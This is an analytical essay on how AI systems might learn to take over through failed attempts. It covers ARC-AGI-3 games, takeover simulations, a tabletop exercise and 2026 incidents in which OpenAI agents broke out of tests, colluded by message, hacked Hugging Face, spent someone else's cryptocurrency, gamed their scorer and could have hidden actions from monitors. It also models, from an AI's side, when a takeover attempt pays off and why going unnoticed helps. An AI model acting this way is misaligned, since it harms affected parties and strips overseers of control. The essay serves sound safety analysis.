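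An AI's ability to learn quickly is real even if it depends on earlier practice with related problems. People also bring a lifetime of experience to a new game, and ARC Prize designed the games to need only basic knowledge that people already have. But if the ability does depend on such practice, an AI will learn fastest where developers have built thousands of practice problems, which affects what we can infer from the scores about takeover. Reed similarly argues that most skills need practice, and nobody has built a set of practice takeovers that includes how real people would respond.

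### Small games and a contested world

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described the games as a "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and said that real-world tasks make the same demands. A model that fails at the games will probably struggle with unfamiliar real-world tasks, but success at the games is weaker evidence that it can handle such tasks. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said that the games have fixed, predictable rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

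Predictable rules make learning much faster. If a button always does the same thing in the same situation, one press is enough to learn what it does. But if an action works 60% of the time and the alternative is known to work 50% of the time, an agent needs about 200 tries for a good chance of telling them apart. Many questions about people are more like the second case, and the people may change their behaviour before the 200th try.

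The player can also see nearly everything that matters on the grid, and the game waits while the player thinks. In a takeover, important events would happen out of sight, and long deliberation would give other people time to act. The guards in the maze followed patterns that Astra could discover and rely on, but a human opponent who saw Astra avoiding the guards would move them.

The largest difference is in the consequences of exploring. In ARC-AGI-3, a player who makes a fatal mistake can restart the level, and wasted actions only lower the score. Suppose instead that each action had a 2% chance of ending the game for good. A player who needed 40 actions would have a 45% chance of surviving to the end. A player who learned twice as fast and needed only 20 would have a 67% chance, which still leaves a one-in-three chance of losing permanently.

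To do better, an agent has to recognize dangerous actions before trying them. In a separate part of the humanoid robot test, the researchers gave the models a dish and told them it was fragile. Laurente-Ticong reports that seven of the nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke it at least once.

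## What a failed attempt costs the AI

An AI that failed at takeover could try again only if people didn't notice the failure, or if their response left it able to continue. If it could usually try again, it could learn by trial and error, as humans did, but if one failure usually ended its attempts, an AI with a crude world model would have little chance to correct that model.

### Four outcomes of a failure

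| Outcome | What the AI learns | What its opponents learn | What a later AI keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | What went wrong, if it can tell | Nothing | Any notes the AI left, and any habits that training reinforced |
| People notice but treat it as a fault | What went wrong and what people notice | One weakness, which they repair | Often the aim, because nobody looked for it |
| People notice and withdraw the system | Little that it can use | A lot, if they study its records | Whatever people publish about the failure |
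| People notice and respond generally | Little that it can use | A lot, which many developers share | Published accounts, but it faces stronger defences |

An AI gains most from a failed attempt when nobody notices it, because then only the AI learns anything. But it can't be sure that nobody noticed, since developers who see something odd might keep quiet and watch.

When people treat a failed attempt as a fault, the developers learn about one weakness and the AI learns what gets their attention. Training on the result might teach the AI to behave better or, as in Christiano's example of the damaged server, to hide what it does.

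Withdrawing the system gives its opponents an advantage, because they can study its records for as long as they like. A general response, such as stricter rules for every developer, also makes takeover harder for AIs that had no part in the failed attempt.

A failed attempt can end one AI's chances of takeover but do little to reduce those of a series of AIs with the same aim. Suppose that half of failures go unnoticed, 30% are mistaken for faults, 15% lead people to withdraw the system, and 5% lead to a response that stops all further attempts. Each failure has a 20% chance of stopping the AI that failed, but only a 5% chance of stopping every AI that shares its aim. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of eventual success is about 5% for the single AI and 17% for the series.

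### Why flawed AIs may act first

Titotal expects people to get plenty of warning because the AIs that are worst at judging their chances will attack first. He compares them to an online gamer who charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

In one simulation, a thousand AIs secretly prepare for a takeover. Each needs ten years but doesn't know this. Their estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, and each AI attacks once its estimated time has passed. The first attack usually comes in under four years. With only ten AIs, it most often comes after about seven and a half years. With three, the first attack has a decent chance of coming on time and an equal chance of coming at least four years too early.

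In another simulation, developers release AIs over five years, during which the preparation an AI needs falls from ten years to one. The first attack typically comes after 1.7 years, from an AI that needed more than seven more years to prepare.

These results depend on the AIs making independent mistakes. If the thousand AIs are copies of three models, and copies make the same estimate, there are only three estimates. The simulations also assume that an AI never checks its progress. A real AI that expected to be ready in three years might discover after three years that it wasn't.

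Titotal also found an exception. When he spread the AI releases over 50 years and let the preparation time fall from 100 years to one, even overconfident early AIs planned to wait for decades, and a later, more capable AI attacked first. When he lowered the early AIs' preparation time to 70 years, a premature attack came first again.

He expects people to respond strongly to a warning shot. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades. The Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power, although it killed far fewer people than many had feared. He thinks even a fatal mistake by a well-meaning AI could turn the public against AI development.

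However, the AI that is worst at judging its chances may also be bad at attacking, and people might laugh at the attempt. Titotal accepts that this could make people complacent if there were only a few such AIs. If there were many, he thinks people would see a series of increasingly serious attacks and understand what was happening.

People could also see every warning and still respond badly. A company might patch each fault just well enough to keep using its model, then build a more capable one and repeat the process. If each round of repairs removed 90% of the obvious faults but only 10% of the well-hidden ones, then after three rounds the model would look much safer because 99.9% of the obvious faults would be gone, but about 73% of the hidden ones would remain.

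### A clear warning that came too late

In a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., the players got a clear warning and still lost. They included well-known AI thinkers and people with government experience, and they worked from *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. When an AI openly went rogue, they spent a few months shutting down AI around the world and unplugging the servers. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had switched off the AIs that might have been able to compete with it. Most of them agreed afterwards that the hidden AI would probably find a way to expand its power.

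The exercise proves very little. One loss is compatible with players losing anywhere from about 3% to 100% of such games. The players also only judged that the hidden AI would win; nobody observed it winning. Whether a superintelligence could win from such a weak position is part of what people disagree about.

The exercise shows how a general response could fail to end the series of attempts. If an AI runs on 10,000 machines and a shutdown reaches 99.9% of them, ten are left. But ten machines might not be enough to run a very large model well, and a model that needed a data centre would be easier to find once most data centres were off.

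### Acting now or waiting

An AI that expects its chances to improve has a good reason to wait, but its developers may replace it first, or a rival may overtake it, as titotal warns. If an AI has ten rivals and each has an independent 10% chance of attempting a takeover within a year, the chance that none of them does is only 35%. A rival's failed attempt also hurts the AI's chances, because it alerts people.

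Let p₁ be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, p₂ its chance if it acts later, and s the probability that it will still be able to act later. Acting now is better if

p₁ > s × p₂

If the AI has a 5% chance of succeeding now and would have a 60% chance later, waiting is better as long as s, the probability that it can still act later, is more than about 8%. So even an AI that will probably lose the ability to act should usually wait for an improvement this large. If it has a 10% chance each month of losing that ability, waiting is better as long as the improvement comes within 23 months. If the monthly chance is 50%, the limit is about three and a half months.

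Companies replace their models quickly. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). But an older model may stay in use after a new one comes out.

A flawed AI may apply the rule correctly to the wrong numbers. If its real chance of success is 5% but it believes it is 50%, it will act now unless it thinks s is above 83%.

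The rule makes several assumptions about what the AI wants:

- It cares only about whether takeover succeeds, and not about when.
- It gets nothing it values from ordinary work.
- It gets nothing it values from a successor's success.
- It has only one attempt.

If success and failure are the only outcomes that matter, the AI's attitude to risk makes no difference, since cautious and bold agents both prefer the higher chance of success. That attitude matters when the AI can also get something by behaving well. Suppose ordinary work gives the AI 30% of the value of a successful takeover and a failed attempt gives it nothing. A risk-neutral AI will then try only if its chance of success is above 30%, and a cautious one needs a higher chance still. An AI that valued control enough might try with a one-in-a-million chance of success, though titotal doubts that developers will build such AIs.

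The AI in the example loses nothing by waiting if its replacement would share its aim and have at least a 5% chance of achieving it. The pressure to act early therefore comes mostly from the prospect of replacement by systems with different aims.

The assumption of a single attempt matters most here. Let q be the chance that the AI can carry on after a failure as if nothing had happened. Acting now is then better if

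p₁ > s × p₂ × [1 − q(1 − p₁)]

If q is 90% and the 5% and 60% stay the same, the AI should wait only if s is more than about 57%, instead of 8%. It loses little by trying early, so people who tolerate failed attempts should expect AIs to make more of them and to start sooner.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Several AI agents accessed external systems without permission in 2026. None was attempting a takeover, but these cases show how long people took to notice and what they did next.

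In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service. By 26 May, some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this at the time, but the people who handled a later security alert did not understand its significance.

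OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a test and advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage and another alert, they took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July.

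Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, five days before OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out.

Other incidents took longer to find. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model came across a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and spent money from it without permission, reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the funds.

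| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet without permission | 26 May | Around the same time | Nothing that prevented a repeat |
| Took control of a shared internal service | From 26 June | 27 June | Let the test continue until the outage |
| Spent someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | Disclosed it in October |
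| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | Stopped the tests and investigated |

The agents first reached the internet 55 days before OpenAI connected their activity to the attack and began to contain it on 20 July. An AI that could make one attempt a day could have made 55 attempts in that time. A slow response can therefore give an AI time for many attempts, even if the response is eventually severe.

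OpenAI had seen several warning signs and treated them as faults to fix or topics to research. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company acknowledged that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

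### What the agents and OpenAI learned

The repairs in early July removed the agents' messages but not everything the agents had learned. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the attack had trained during the period when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. Agents using this model soon found new ways to do both.

OpenAI later found that complicated cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. It also found that training had reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in its tests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, explains that when the scoring program doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the cheating, so the model cheats more next time.

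This is good evidence that later agents can benefit from successes nobody noticed, even after people delete the agents' notes. It is less clear how much of the behaviour came from training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants outsiders to investigate, along with whether developers' fixes address the real causes.

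Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored their test, because many had impossible tasks.

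Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent would recruit others that had little time left and persuade them to try something that might ruin their runs. A failure that ended one agent's run could still help the group, much as early humans could learn from a neighbouring band's fatal mistake.

The agents also had a crude model of their situation. They believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, and many kept working for days because of this. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the extra work did not raise their scores. Hundreds of agents made rapid progress on the technical problems, where they could see at once whether something worked, but they never corrected this mistaken belief because they had no way to test it.

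Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week in July. Even so, investigators had more than a thousand records of what the agents did and wrote while reasoning. Opponents of a human conspiracy rarely get that kind of evidence. Once OpenAI looked into this failure, it learned a lot from it.

### Pauses and resumptions

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and did much more than repair a fault. It quarantined the research model, paused some training of models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until after its August report.

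OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, Condon reported on 26 September in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The company had just disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. It later gave a different reason for the pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026): a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of the pause at 11 days.

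During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found. So people can also use AIs to practise for failures, and use what they learn to improve their defences. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

Outside pressure also grew. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI replied that every major AI company has had the same problem. The same day, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent groups that will assess its models from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but complained that they fell short of an earlier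 promise to give assessors the same access as employees.

Development continued throughout. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety requirements, but released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after California sued. In early December it agreed to make its Astra models available to more developers and businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

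UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose a longer delay, postponing the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay and called for laws that would bind every company. The US government has been less willing to slow down. President Trump said in September that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" (quoted in Condon).

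### Would people tolerate an attempt at takeover?

The people involved in these incidents tolerated a lot of failure. They withdrew one model and stopped some work for days or weeks, then built more capable systems. If AIs had been learning how to take over, this response would have ended one research model's attempts, but its successors could have kept trying.

But people had reasons to be tolerant that would not apply to an open bid for control. The agents were trying to pass a test, they did limited damage, and their written reasoning made their motives fairly clear. Governments would probably respond much more strongly to an AI trying to overthrow them.

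Developers would have to recognize a failed takeover attempt before they could respond to it. An AI seeking control might begin the same way as one cheating on a test, by leaving its test environment and gaining access to other systems, so after the incidents of 2026 its developers might mistake the attempt for cheating. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Thezvi complained that people have "become numb" to misaligned models and respond only when misbehaviour causes practical problems. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get.

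Faster detection would reduce the number of attempts even if people stayed just as tolerant. OpenAI did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning during the tests that led to the attack. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

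This works only while the monitors can see what the agents are doing. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness in October that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not checked the fixes.
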